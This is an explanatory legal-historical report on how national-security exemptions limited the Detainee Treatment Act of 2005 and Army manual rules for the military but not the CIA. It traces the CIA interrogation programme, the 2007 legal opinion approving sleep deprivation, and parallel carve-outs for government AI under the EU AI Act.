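# National-Security Exemptions and Legal Limits on Interrogation and Government AI

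## What is a national-security exemption, and when does it weaken a law?

A national-security exemption is a provision, or a limit in a law's scope, that leaves certain agencies, systems or purposes outside a rule because they serve national security. Such exemptions appear in rules on how governments question prisoners and, more recently, on how they use artificial intelligence. The interrogation case is older and much better documented. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 required the Department of Defense, but no other agency, to use only the interrogation techniques in a published Army manual. In 2006, a US military interrogator was therefore limited to those techniques, while a CIA interrogator questioning a prisoner at one of the agency's secret sites was not.

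Officials described both sides of the contrast on 6 September 2006. At a Pentagon press conference, Lieutenant General Jeff Kimmons, the Army's senior intelligence officer, presented a new edition of the manual, FM 2-22.3, which contained nineteen approaches to questioning. "No other techniques are authorized within the Department of Defense," he said (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing with Deputy Assistant Secretary Stimson and Lt. Gen. Kimmons*, 2006). The manual also banned several acts by name, including hooding, forced nudity, mock executions, the use of dogs, and waterboarding, which CBS News explained as simulated drowning.

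In a speech the same day, published by the White House as *President Discusses Creation of Military Commissions to Try Suspected Terrorists* (2006), President George W. Bush acknowledged that a separate CIA programme had used "an alternative set of procedures". He would not describe them because, he said, terrorists would learn to resist them. He announced that fourteen of the CIA's prisoners were now in military custody at Guantanamo Bay, where the new manual would govern their questioning, and he wanted the CIA programme to continue for future captives. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom Bush described as the mastermind of the September 11 attacks, therefore came under the manual through a change of custodian, without any change in the law.

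This is because the rule on techniques in the U.S. Congress' *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005* (2005) protects any person in the custody or effective control of the Department of Defense, or in one of its facilities. The rule depends on who holds the prisoner, regardless of who employs the questioner. Kimmons told reporters that a visitor from another agency who wanted to question a military detainee had to accept a military escort and use only the manual's techniques. Texas Public Radio (2006) carried a report that evening that listed the limit to Defense Department facilities among the "major loopholes" in the new rules.

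### Six forms

Drafters can leave an agency or an activity out of a rule in at least six ways.

- By agency: the rule names a body that may do otherwise. When President Barack Obama extended the manual across the government by executive order in 2009, he let the FBI and other law-enforcement agencies keep their own non-coercive techniques.
- By system: a rule on government software can leave out every "national security system", a US legal category of information systems that turns on military or intelligence function or on classification.
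- By purpose: the European Union's AI Act, in its Article 2, leaves out AI that serves national security, whoever runs it. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, point to a similar carve-out in the Council of Europe's convention on AI.
- By place or type of custody: the 2005 rule on techniques did not protect people in custody under criminal or immigration law. The later statute that extended the manual to every agency, in the text that FindLaw publishes, carries the words "in any armed conflict".
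- By waiver: an official may set the rule aside in a particular case, usually with notice to the legislature. A defence secretary with the power to approve a twentieth technique on request would hold a waiver. Cully Stimson, the Pentagon's detainee-affairs chief, said that the 2006 manual offered none, though he knew that people had asked for waivers in the past.
- By silence: the law names one department and does not mention the others. The 2005 rule on techniques took this form too.

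Exemption by silence is the easiest kind to miss, because nothing in the text looks like an exemption and a reader has to know which agencies lie outside the named department. Exemptions by purpose raise a different difficulty. It is easy to tell whether an agency is the CIA, but agencies describe their own purposes, and an ordinary police force can describe its work as national security if nobody checks.

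### Which intelligence agencies belong to the Department of Defense

The Intelligence Community is the group of US agencies that carry out intelligence work. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) lists its members, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community* page groups the current eighteen by parent department.

| Where they sit | Members | Does a law that binds only the Department of Defense cover them? |
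|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense (9) | National Security Agency; Defense Intelligence Agency; National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; National Reconnaissance Office; intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force | Yes |
| Independent (2) | CIA; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | No |
| Other departments (7) | FBI; Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office; Coast Guard Intelligence; intelligence offices of Homeland Security, Energy, State and the Treasury | No |

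The Congressional Research Service (2024) and *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees* (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026), a report on staff cuts at the office that coordinates the eighteen, give the same total.

A law that binds "the Department of Defense" covers half the Intelligence Community, including the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, but not the CIA or the FBI. A law that exempts "the intelligence community" also exempts nine parts of the Defense Department, even if its sponsors thought of it as a law about the military.

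Some agencies are hard to classify. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites, is a Defense Department agency with CIA staff working inside it. The Coast Guard is an armed service, but its intelligence arm belongs to Homeland Security, so "the armed forces" and "the Department of Defense" don't cover the same organizations. The statute also lets the President add members to the intelligence community without a vote in Congress, as can the Director of National Intelligence and a department head acting together. The Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office joined in 2006, but Congress didn't add the agency to the definition until 2010. If an exemption uses this definition, the executive branch has some power to widen the exemption.

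### How easily each kind of limit comes undone

Limits on an agency can come from a statute, an executive order, the agency's own policy or a contract, and who can remove a limit depends on its source. For example, a White House order of September 2025 gave the Defense Department the secondary title "Department of War", but left statutory references to the Department of Defense in effect until the law changes. USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War* explains that only Congress can rename a department. Older laws that bind the Department of Defense therefore still apply to it.

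A statute is the hardest of the four to undo because Congress has to pass another one. Some statutes also restrict how a later statute can displace them. The U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment* chapter bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. This means abuse short of torture, and US law uses constitutional standards to determine what counts. Only a later statute that specifically repeals, modifies or supersedes the ban can displace it, so a vague clause in a future budget law should not be enough.

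A president can revoke an existing executive order by signing a new one. Obama's order of 22 January 2009 revoked one that Bush had issued in July 2007, along with every executive directive on detention or interrogation that conflicted with the new rules. A later president could revoke Obama's order in the same way.

Agency policy is even weaker, because the agency can rewrite it without asking the President. The Pentagon did so in 2006, when it replaced its 1994 detention policy and its 1992 interrogation manual.

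A contract comes last, although the case is less clear-cut. It binds only the parties who sign it, it expires, and an agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another supplier. But the agency usually needs the supplier's consent to change a contract during its term, while it can change its own policy without that consent. In 2006 the Pentagon used contracts to support its other rules. Its new detention directive required agreements with contractors at its detention sites to include clauses on the treatment of detainees.

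This ranking can mislead when a strong instrument takes its content from a weak one. The 2005 Act is a statute, but it limited the military to the techniques listed in the Army manual, which the Army writes. Garcia (2006) noted in *Interrogation of Detainees*, an analysis for Congress published weeks after the Act passed, that nothing in the Act stopped the Defense Department from amending the manual later. The department did so that September, keeping the old approaches and adding three: a good-cop, bad-cop routine, posing as an interrogator from another country, and keeping certain detainees apart from one another. None of the three comes close to what the manual banned by name. Still, the statute bound the military to a list that was itself agency policy, so anyone reading a law of this kind needs to check who controls the document it refers to.

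### Exempt is not the same as unregulated

In 2006 the manual did not bind the CIA, but a good deal of other law did. The 2005 law's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment covers everyone in the custody or physical control of the US government, whatever their nationality or location. As Garcia pointed out, the ban applied to intelligence agencies as well as the military. The War Crimes Act and the federal crimes of torture, assault and maiming applied too. These are general laws, which bind an agency even when a particular statute leaves it out.

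An exempt agency may also work under a separate regime, a set of rules for security services that replaces the ordinary ones. As Bush described it, the CIA programme had some features of such a regime: legal review by the Justice Department, oversight by the CIA's inspector general, and more than 250 hours of extra training for those who did the most sensitive questioning.

The exemption mostly changed the kind of rule interrogators had to follow. The military had a closed list, so an interrogator could look up whether he was allowed to put a hood on a prisoner. The CIA instead had a standard that barred any treatment the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution would prohibit. Courts ask, in part, whether official conduct "shocks the conscience". They had applied such tests to American prisons and police stations, finding for example that guards broke the Constitution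 when they cuffed a man to a hitching post for longer than safety required. Garcia thought it unclear whether the same acts would break the law if the prisoner were a terrorist suspect abroad.

The effect of a standard that loose depends heavily on who interprets it. For the CIA, the government's own lawyers did so in secret. Loose standards can also worry the agency. In the same speech, Bush complained that the Geneva Conventions' bans on humiliating and degrading treatment were "vague and undefined" and could expose US personnel to prosecution, and he asked Congress for a list of specific offences.

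### Three tests

The existence of an exemption does not show that it has weakened a law, because every exemption leaves some law in place. No court or statute provides a way to measure the weakening. The three tests below are for comparing cases and have no legal standing. An exemption weakens a law most when the exempt agency may do what others may not, when sensitive work moves to that agency, and when nobody can enforce the law that remains.

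The permission test is whether an exemption lets an agency do what others may not. The FBI's exemption in the 2009 order added little. The bureau could go outside the Army's list, but only to use authorized methods that seek voluntary statements and involve no force, threats or promises. The CIA appears to have had wider permission in 2006. Bush kept the methods secret, so his speech alone does not show how far they went beyond the Army manual. But he called the procedures "tough" and the programme vital, and he asked Congress to help keep it going, which he probably would not have done if the manual had allowed the same methods.

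The movement test is whether sensitive work stays with the exempt agency or moves to it. An exemption weakens a law less when it fits what an agency already does than when it attracts other agencies' work. The transfer of the fourteen prisoners in 2006 was reassuring because it moved them to the stricter rule, but it also shows that such a move needs only an administrative decision, not a new law. Work can also leave the government altogether. In Garcia's reading, the ban on cruel treatment apparently did not prevent US agencies from handing a prisoner to a country that would mistreat him, as long as the United States no longer had custody or control, though other laws and treaties might.

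With AI, a government may only need to reclassify a tool to avoid a law's limits. Prabu and Wisniak warn that European governments can avoid the AI Act's safeguards by classifying facial recognition or passenger screening as a national-security tool. Their examples so far give reason for concern but don't show a government using the exemption this way. They report that France did not rely on national security when it approved AI cameras for the 2024 Olympics, and that Hungary had not relied on it for its use of facial recognition on protesters.

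The enforcement test is whether anyone can enforce the law that remains. Somebody has to learn of a breach and have the power to act on it. Kimmons said that every service member had a duty to report abuse and that, although the manual was doctrine, breaking orders based on it could be punished under military law. For the CIA, Bush cited Justice Department and CIA lawyers, the inspector general, and briefings to a small number of congressional leaders. Only the congressional leaders were outside the executive branch, and the public could see none of this oversight. The 2005 Act also gave US personnel a defence if they did not know that an officially approved practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice counted in their favour. A government lawyer's approval could therefore settle what the standard meant and later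 help protect the officer who relied on it.

Outsiders sometimes gain access despite a national-security objection. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish civil-society group, asked for the source code of BOSCO, the software that decides who receives help with electricity bills, and the government refused on national-security grounds. Prabu and Wisniak report that Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered access. In Serbia, the government gave the same reason for refusing to show the state's own equality commissioner the algorithm behind a system for distributing social benefits.

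## Why did the 2005 detainee law bind the military but not the CIA?

Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war in Vietnam, wrote the core of the Detainee Treatment Act as two separate rules. One limited interrogation to the methods in the Army manual, and from the first version he put before the Senate it named only the Department of Defense. The other banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any part of the US government. The White House spent the autumn of 2005 trying to exempt the CIA from this ban, and failed. The CIA was free of the manual because McCain's own draft had never applied that rule to the agency, not because its defenders had won a concession.

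### Confusion after Abu Ghraib

McCain was responding to the abuse of Iraqi prisoners by American guards at Abu Ghraib, which became public in 2004, and to confusion over the military's own rules. Garcia, in a 2009 update of his analysis for Congress, traces the confusion to December 2002, when the Defense Department approved harsher methods for suspected al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters than the manual allowed, including hooding, stripping, the use of dogs and up to four hours of forced standing. Early in 2003, after criticism inside the military, the department withdrew most of these methods but kept some available with high-level approval. Captain Ian Fishback, who had served with the 82nd Airborne Division in Afghanistan and Iraq, wrote to McCain that he had asked for seventeen months which standards applied to detainees and had not received a clear answer.

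Senators disagreed about whether confusion over the rules had caused the abuse. In the debate of 5 October 2005, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2006* (2005), McCain said that it had led to abuses in the field. Jeff Sessions of Alabama pointed out that when a judge asked one of the convicted Abu Ghraib guards whether she was preparing prisoners for interrogation, she said no and agreed that the abuse was just a way to embarrass them.

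The manual rule probably covered only the Defense Department because its supporters talked almost entirely about soldiers. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006* (2005), McCain said in July that some senators "may like to see this expanded" to prisoners held by other agencies, but he said no more about it. More than two dozen retired officers wrote to support him. They complained that the country had one set of rules "for our military, and another for the CIA", yet for agencies outside the Defense Department they asked only that no loophole permit cruel or degrading treatment.

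The recent defeat of a measure covering the CIA may also have mattered. In the autumn of 2004 the Senate voted 96 to 2 for a bill that would have extended a ban on torture and inhumane treatment to the CIA by name and required the agency and the Pentagon to report their interrogation methods to Congress. Dawn's *White House says it fought torture curbs* reported that on 18 October the White House budget chief and the national security adviser wrote to negotiators that the measure would give foreign prisoners legal protections "to which they are not now entitled". Four negotiators, two from each party, dropped it. This left the CIA without an explicit ban on lesser abuse or a duty to report. The headline of UPI's *Bipartisan lawmakers let CIA use torture* (2005) overstated the effect, because the federal crime of torture applied to the CIA with or without the measure.

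In 2005 Senate leaders pulled the defence policy bill from the floor, so McCain combined his two rules into one amendment to a military spending bill. The Senate adopted it 90 to 9 on 5 October, and all nine opponents were Republicans. Ted Stevens of Alaska, who led the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, voted against it on behalf of people who worked for the United States in dangerous places but were "not in uniform". He promised to try to fix the problem when the House and Senate negotiated the final text.

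### The effort to exempt the CIA

Later that month Vice President Dick Cheney and the CIA director, Porter Goss, proposed a change of wording to McCain. CBS News' *W. House Looks To Weaken Abuse Ban* reported that the ban on cruelty would not apply to secret counterterrorism operations abroad by agencies other than the Pentagon, if the President found them "vital to the protection of the United States or its citizens". The change combined exemptions by agency, purpose and place, and let the President decide when they applied. McCain refused, saying it "would basically allow the CIA to engage in torture."

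In July, McCain told the Senate that if a prisoner had information about an immediate threat, he supposed the President could lawfully decide to take "whatever actions are necessary". But he would not put such a power into the statute, and the final Act has none.

Cheney also made his case to Republican senators at a closed meeting. JURIST's *Cheney pushing GOP senators for CIA torture exemption* (2005), citing one anonymous senator, reports that he argued the CIA should be free to use cruel, inhuman or degrading methods if the President thought them necessary. That argument matches the written proposal. The Senate responded by adding McCain's text to the revived policy bill by voice vote, as a backup. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Take On Bush With Torture Ban Proposal* reports that McCain promised to keep attaching it to every important bill until it became law.

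Bush had threatened to veto the spending bill over the amendment, but he gave way in mid-December. The negotiators kept McCain's wording and added a legal defence for interrogators, which was roughly what the administration got instead of an exemption.

Some press coverage blurred the two rules. The Washington Times (2005) wrote that the White House opposed the proposal because it would put CIA interrogators under the same rules as uniformed personnel. That was true of the ban on cruelty but not of the manual rule. The New York Times had correctly reported in October that the manual rule would not cover CIA techniques, in an article reproduced in PEN America's *Senate Moves to Protect Military Prisoners Despite Veto Threat*.

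### The Act, clause by clause

Section 1002 prohibits using any "treatment or technique of interrogation not authorized by and listed in" the Army manual on anyone in the Defense Department's custody or effective control. In December 2002 the department could approve new methods by memorandum. Because the Act required methods to be "listed," a new one had to be added to the manual first.

The exception for criminal and immigration custody would cover, for example, a suspect in a military jail on federal charges. The section also leaves intact any constitutional rights prisoners have.

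Stevens predicted that American officers, who were working in the field with teams from several countries and agencies, would get around the words "custody" and "effective control" by letting a partner take the prisoner. He meant this as an argument against the amendment, but it also fairly describes how a rule based on custody can fail.

**Section 1003** bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any agency, anywhere. Congress specified that the ban applies everywhere because of how administration lawyers had interpreted the UN Convention Against Torture. The United States had ratified that treaty, which also forbids such treatment, with a reservation that tied the term's meaning to the US Constitution. The lawyers concluded that the treaty's ban did not protect foreigners held abroad. McCain cited a letter from Abraham Sofaer, who had negotiated the treaty for President Reagan, saying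 that the Reagan administration never intended this. Section 1003 still uses the constitutional standard but applies it regardless of a detainee's nationality or location. Garcia reads it as prohibiting any treatment that would be unconstitutional if it happened inside the United States.

The negotiators added Section 1004, a good-faith defence that applies only to officially authorized practices in detaining and questioning foreign terrorism suspects. It is not an immunity, and Garcia thought it did not cover people who exceeded their authorization or senior officials who approved a practice without carrying it out.

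The remaining sections deal with reviews of detainees' status and with training Iraqi forces. Section 1006 required the Pentagon to translate the manual into Arabic and give it to every Iraqi unit that Americans trained. Congress was evidently not very worried about who read the manual, although Stevens had warned that terrorists prepare for American interrogation methods.

### Sleep deprivation under a list and under a standard

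Suppose that an interrogator in 2007 wants to keep a prisoner awake for four days.

Section 1002 allows military interrogators to use only the nineteen approaches listed in the manual. Sleep deprivation isn't one of them, so it is forbidden, even though it isn't among the eight acts that the manual prohibits by name. Garcia reports that the manual requires at least four hours of continuous sleep every 24 hours for prisoners kept apart from others under the technique called separation.

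A list leaves less room for interpretation, but this rule is still ambiguous. If the 24-hour periods are fixed, a prisoner could sleep for the first four hours of one period and the last four of the next, with 40 hours awake in between. No reading of the rule allows four days without sleep, though, and an interrogator can see that without asking a lawyer.

The CIA interrogator has no list of approved techniques, so he needs to know whether depriving a prisoner of sleep for four days would violate the Constitution. The nearest precedents are criminal cases in which courts found prolonged police questioning unconstitutional. In one, police held a man incommunicado for sixteen days, though they questioned him for only an hour a day. But courts also consider the circumstances when deciding whether conduct "shocks the conscience," and a government lawyer can argue that a terrorist who knows about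 a coming attack is nothing like a burglary suspect. A prisoner's lawyer would respond that a constitutional minimum is meant to apply even when the government is under pressure, but at a secret site only the government's lawyer is there to argue.

The Office of Legal Counsel is the Justice Department office whose opinions tell executive agencies what the law allows. In a then-secret opinion issued on 20 July 2007, it concluded that the CIA could keep certain al-Qaeda prisoners awake for up to 96 hours at a stretch, and up to 180 hours in a 30-day period, without violating section 1003. Interrogators could use physical restraints to keep a prisoner awake. The office withdrew the opinion in June 2009, saying the opinion no longer reflected its views.

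So the same method, under the same Act, was plainly unlawful at a military prison, while staff at a CIA site had been told it was lawful. The opinion may still have been wrong about section 1003.

In the 2005 debate, Senator Richard Durbin described questioning Timothy Flanigan, a former White House lawyer whom Bush had nominated as deputy attorney general. Flanigan told him that inhumane treatment was "not susceptible to a succinct definition". When Durbin asked whether a mock execution would be inhumane, Flanigan said it depended on the facts and circumstances, whereas the 2006 manual bans mock executions outright.

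A standard like section 1003 has an advantage over a list because it covers cruel methods that no drafter has thought of. Stevens objected that the list would need thousands of pages, though the finished manual has only nineteen entries, and that it would expose soldiers to prosecution for crossing a line by accident.

### What the President and the Army could still change

Bush signed the spending bill on 30 December 2005 and the policy bill, which contained the same detainee rules, a week later. Teaching American History's *Statement on Signing the Detainee Treatment Act* (2005) includes both the Act and the statement Bush issued at the first signing. In that statement, he said the executive branch would interpret the detainee provisions consistently with his constitutional authority to supervise that branch and to act as commander in chief.

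A signing statement cannot amend a law, but Bush used this one to tell officials how to read the Act and to preserve the claim that a president might override its limits in wartime. The administration had made a similar argument against the amendment in Congress, and McCain had replied that the Constitution gives Congress the power to "make Rules concerning Captures on Land and Water". Bush did not say he would ignore the Act, and he named no method he thought he could still order. But his reservation covered the whole detainee title, so in principle it applied to the manual rule as well as the ban on cruelty.

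The Army could rewrite the manual. McCain reassured the Senate that it "could be changed at any time". Sessions saw this as a reason to vote no, because he thought a statute should be permanent and this one would be "a moving law".

Section 1003's ban on cruelty also applied to the military, so it limited what the Army could add to the manual. Within that limit, Congress let the Army decide the contents and did not require the manual to be public. In 2005 McCain expected the new edition to have a classified annex, and section 1002 would have allowed the Army to put techniques there. The Army itself restricted the three approaches it added in 2006. Each needed higher-level approval, and interrogators could not use one of them, separation, on lawful prisoners of war.

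### Hamdan and separate terms for the CIA

In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3, a provision shared by the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, which the administration had long denied. Common Article 3 forbids cruel treatment and "outrages upon personal dignity", which is arguably stricter than section 1003. The War Crimes Act made every violation of Common Article 3 a crime, so a CIA interrogator might now face prosecution for treatment that government lawyers had cleared under the 2005 Act.

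Congress responded with the Military Commissions Act, which Bush signed on 17 October 2006. It gave him the specific list of offences he had requested in September. Only the violations of Common Article 3 on that list remained war crimes, including murder, rape, mutilation, torture and some less severe forms of cruel treatment. Congress also did not make every breach of section 1003 a crime, although a bill from Senator John Warner would have done so. An interrogator could therefore break the 2005 Act without committing a war crime.

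The 2006 law also extended the section 1004 defence back to 11 September 2001 for certain war-crimes charges, and required the government to provide or pay for lawyers for personnel facing cases over authorized interrogations. It barred people from invoking the Geneva Conventions in civil suits against the United States or its agents, which removed one of the few ways to get a judge to rule on the CIA's conduct. It let the President interpret the conventions by published executive order, as long as he did not permit the "grave breaches" that the law still treated as crimes.

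Bush used that power on 20 July 2007, the same day as the opinion on sleep deprivation. Executive Order 13440 set terms for a CIA detention and interrogation programme. The programme was limited to foreign members or supporters of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated groups who were likely to have information about attacks or the groups' leaders. The order thus created a separate regime, with its own public rules for one agency and one class of prisoner.

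The Army manual listed the techniques interrogators could use, while the order only prohibited categories of conduct, including torture, the cruelty that the 2005 Act banned, serious violence, and acts meant to denigrate a prisoner's religion. It also barred acts of personal abuse "done for the purpose of humiliating or degrading" someone, if any reasonable person would consider them beyond human decency. Because this ban depended on purpose, an interrogator could argue that he had stripped or slapped a prisoner to get information, not to humiliate him.

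The order did not mention sleep deprivation, waterboarding, hooding or prolonged standing. The manual barred any technique it did not mention, but under the order an interrogator had to ask lawyers whether an unmentioned technique was legal. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion approved sleep deprivation, restricting a prisoner's diet, slapping his face or abdomen, holding his head still and grabbing him by the collar. The public could read the order in the Federal Register but not the opinion, and even in 2009 Garcia found it unclear whether Bush's officials had thought the order barred waterboarding.

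## What did the CIA do once the military alone was bound?

By the time Bush signed the Detainee Treatment Act, the CIA had done most of what made its programme notorious. Of the 119 people Senate investigators counted in CIA custody, 117 had arrived by the end of 2005. By April 2006 the agency had used its harsh "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone them. It questioned the last, an al-Qaeda suspect named Muhammad Rahim, in the second half of 2007, when the Army manual bound every military interrogator but not the CIA.

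These figures come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff spent nearly four years on more than six million pages of CIA records. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014) that the public received a summary of about 500 pages, while the full 6,700-page study stayed classified.

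In 2007 the CIA gave the Justice Department a lower count, saying it had held 98 people and used the techniques on 30. The committee found that the agency had never compiled a complete list, and that at least 26 of the 119 did not meet the standard the President had set for detention. The CIA held one of them, a man with an intellectual disability, only to get a relative to talk.

### The programme before the Act

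| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2001 | Bush authorizes the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects. His memorandum does not mention interrogation. |
| March 2002 | Abu Zubaydah becomes the CIA's first prisoner. |
| 1 August 2002 | The Office of Legal Counsel approves ten techniques for use on him. |
| November 2002 | A half-naked prisoner chained to a concrete floor dies, probably of cold, at a site code-named COBALT. |
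| January 2003 | The CIA's director issues the first formal guidelines. The agency has by now detained 40 people. |
| Mid-2004 | The CIA suspends the techniques after its inspector general recommends getting updated legal advice. |
| End of 2004 | The total reaches at least 113. |
| May 2005 | The Office of Legal Counsel issues three more opinions approving CIA techniques. |
| 30 December 2005 | Bush signs the Detainee Treatment Act. The total stands at 117. |
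| 6 September 2006 | Bush announces the transfer of fourteen prisoners to Guantanamo Bay. |
| 20 July 2007 | The Office of Legal Counsel approves six techniques. |
| 21 July to 8 November 2007 | Interrogators use them on Rahim. |
| March 2008 | The CIA moves Rahim to Guantanamo. It holds nobody after April. |

The early interrogations relied on secret interpretations of general law, above all the criminal ban on torture. In late 2001, CIA lawyers were discussing whether officials who tortured a prisoner to save lives could plead necessity. The Office of Legal Counsel took up the idea in a memorandum to the White House on 1 August 2002. In a second opinion that day, it approved the specific techniques for Abu Zubaydah. PBS's *What the CIA Did to Its Detainees* lists the methods the attorney general had approved orally in July, including waterboarding, slamming a prisoner against a wall, cramped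 confinement, stress positions and sleep deprivation.

Interrogators went beyond these approvals. They used techniques on at least 17 prisoners without permission from headquarters. Until mid-2004 they also used nudity, restricted diets, slaps to the abdomen and dousing with cold water, none of which the Justice Department had approved. Abu Zubaydah became unresponsive during one waterboarding session. In internal records, the CIA described Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's waterboarding as a series of near drownings.

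The rules also influenced where the CIA held people. In autumn 2001, it concluded that American military bases were its best option. It later decided against a base for Abu Zubaydah, partly because holding him on one would have meant declaring him to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The CIA was therefore already avoiding military custody and its duties nearly four years before the Act made custody the test for whether the manual applied.

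The Office of Legal Counsel issued three secret opinions in May 2005. Two, dated 10 May, dealt with the torture statute. The third, dated 30 May, concluded that the CIA's techniques would not violate the substance of the Convention Against Torture's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. So when section 1003 applied that standard worldwide seven months later, the office had already decided that the standard allowed what the CIA wanted to do.

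### Suspension and the move to Guantanamo

The Act, followed by the *Hamdan* ruling in June 2006, led the CIA to suspend its interrogation techniques. The agency had reacted in much the same way to its inspector general in 2004. It cared whether it had legal cover, and both times it resumed using the techniques after Justice Department lawyers provided some.

The Act did little to shrink the programme, though. The CIA took in only four people in 2005, before Bush signed the Act. Press disclosures and nervous host governments had forced the CIA to move prisoners from one country after another, and by March 2006 it was operating in a single country. Since early 2005 it had been asking the Defense Department to take many of its prisoners, without success. Talking points for the CIA director's meeting with Bush in January 2006 included a warning that the programme "could collapse of its own weight".

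After the transfer of the fourteen, the agency held only two more people, first a man known as al-Hadi and then Rahim. It handed al-Hadi to the Defense Department in 2007, and the committee's totals imply that interrogators did not use the techniques on him.

### How the 2007 opinion approved six techniques

*The Interrogation of Muhammad Rahim* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2014) reports that Rahim was captured in Pakistan on 25 June 2007. On 3 July, John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, told Steven Bradbury, who led the Office of Legal Counsel, that the agency was expecting a "new guest" and would need a signed opinion within days. After Rahim arrived, interrogators questioned him once, but he would not answer questions about threats or the whereabouts of al-Qaeda's leaders. They then left him in a cell for a week without questioning while they waited for approval.

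The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the War Crimes Act, the Detainee Treatment Act* (2007), which Bradbury signed on 20 July, omits the most violent methods of 2002, including waterboarding. But the six techniques it covers include the restricted diet and the abdominal slap, which interrogators had used before mid-2004 without Justice Department approval.

Bradbury first narrowed the standard. Of the three constitutional amendments behind section 1003, the Fourteenth binds the states, not the federal government. The Eighth, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, protects people after conviction, and these prisoners had not been convicted. That left the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Because section 1003 refers to "treatment or punishment", he read it as including only the guarantee's limits on what officials may do to a person, and none of its procedural rights.

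The test for those limits is whether conduct "shocks the conscience". Bradbury distinguished this from whether questioning is coercive, which determines whether a confession can be used in court. He relied on *Chavez v. Martinez*, a 2003 Supreme Court case about police who questioned a man with gunshot wounds while he was in severe pain and thought he was dying. By Bradbury's count, at least five justices had declined to ban all "unusually coercive" questioning. He allowed that torture might be unconstitutional however valuable the information, but said that the constitutionality of anything less would depend on the circumstances. He had already concluded that the six techniques were not torture.

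He then divided the test into two parts. One was whether the treatment was proportionate to the government's interest, in this case preventing mass murder. Bradbury cited CIA claims that the techniques had exposed several plots, including one to crash an airliner into a Los Angeles skyscraper. He also listed safeguards. The CIA's director had to approve each interrogation plan personally, for no more than 30 days at a time, and medical staff could stop a session. He treated the agency's figure of 30 prisoners out of 98 as proof that it was selective.

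The other part was whether the treatment was outrageous by the standards of traditional and current government practice. Several precedents went against the CIA, but Bradbury argued that each differed from the CIA's case. State Department reports had criticized other countries for sleep deprivation, but he called those diplomatic statements about regimes with worse motives. The European Court of Human Rights had found that five British methods in Northern Ireland, including sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading in combination, but he wrote that the court had not considered whether a government interest could justify them. In the CIA's favour, he cited military courses that expose American troops to similar methods to teach them resistance, though he conceded that a trainee knows the ordeal will soon end.

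The Army manual was an awkward precedent because it was the American government's current rulebook for questioning prisoners in the same conflict. Bradbury admitted that it seemed to be evidence of a contrary practice. He answered that Congress had applied the manual to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, which he said showed that the military worked in a different tradition. He added that the senior officials who approved the 2006 edition knew about the CIA programme, and could ban methods for the military because they could still transfer an important prisoner to the agency.

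This argument uses the CIA's exemption from the manual rule as a reason to read the other rule, which did cover the CIA, more loosely. The inference is weak, because the manual rule's supporters had been thinking about soldiers. Silence about the CIA hardly shows that Congress thought harsher methods acceptable there.

Bradbury had better evidence in the Military Commissions Act of 2006. McCain and other sponsors had said publicly that it would let the CIA programme continue. According to the CIA, its director had also briefed McCain and the full intelligence committees on the six techniques, and nobody had objected. But the Senate committee later found that the agency had given the Justice Department inaccurate accounts of senators' views. Senator Warner, who helped negotiate the law, had said on the Senate floor that it clearly prohibited methods including sleep deprivation and prolonged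 standing. Bradbury reported this in a footnote but gave such statements little weight because members had contradicted one another.

Bradbury spent longest on sleep deprivation. Guards would shackle a prisoner upright, often in an adult diaper. He conceded this would be "extremely unpleasant" and sometimes painful, but relied on CIA assurances that staff would stop if the prisoner hallucinated or his legs swelled dangerously. The prisoner would not know about the 96-hour limit and might fear the treatment would never end. Bradbury considered that fear part of the method's legitimate purpose, because the CIA believed prisoners kept silent when they expected mild treatment.

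Nearly every factual step depended on what the CIA told him, and the Justice Department did not check it. Some of the errors made little difference, such as the share of prisoners on whom the agency had used the techniques, which was 33 percent by the committee's figures instead of 31 percent. The error about safeguards was more serious. The committee found that at least five earlier prisoners had disturbing hallucinations during sleep deprivation, and that interrogators continued in at least two of those cases. If the CIA's claims about plots and safeguards were wrong, the proportionality argument loses most of its support. The Office of Legal Counsel (2009) withdrew four earlier opinions on CIA interrogations two months before it withdrew this one.

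### Muhammad Rahim

Interrogators began the day after Bradbury signed. CIA records, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence summarizes them, show eight sessions of sleep deprivation.

| Session | Dates in 2007 | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 to 25 July | 104.5 |
| 2 | After eight hours of sleep | 62 |
| 3 | Before 20 August | 13 |
| 4 | From 20 August | 104 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | Between 28 August and 2 September | 32.5, 12 and 12 |
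| 8 | 2 to 8 November | 138.5 |

The total is 478.5 hours, or almost twenty days. The first session ended when Rahim described seeing and hearing things that were not there. A psychologist decided he was faking, and the interrogators let him sleep for eight hours, then kept him awake for another 62 hours.

The CIA used nearly all of the 180 hours allowed in 30 days. Its first three sessions totaled 179.5 hours. In August, headquarters consulted the Justice Department and stopped the fourth session at 104 hours. This brought the 30-day total, which still included the second and third sessions, to 179 hours.

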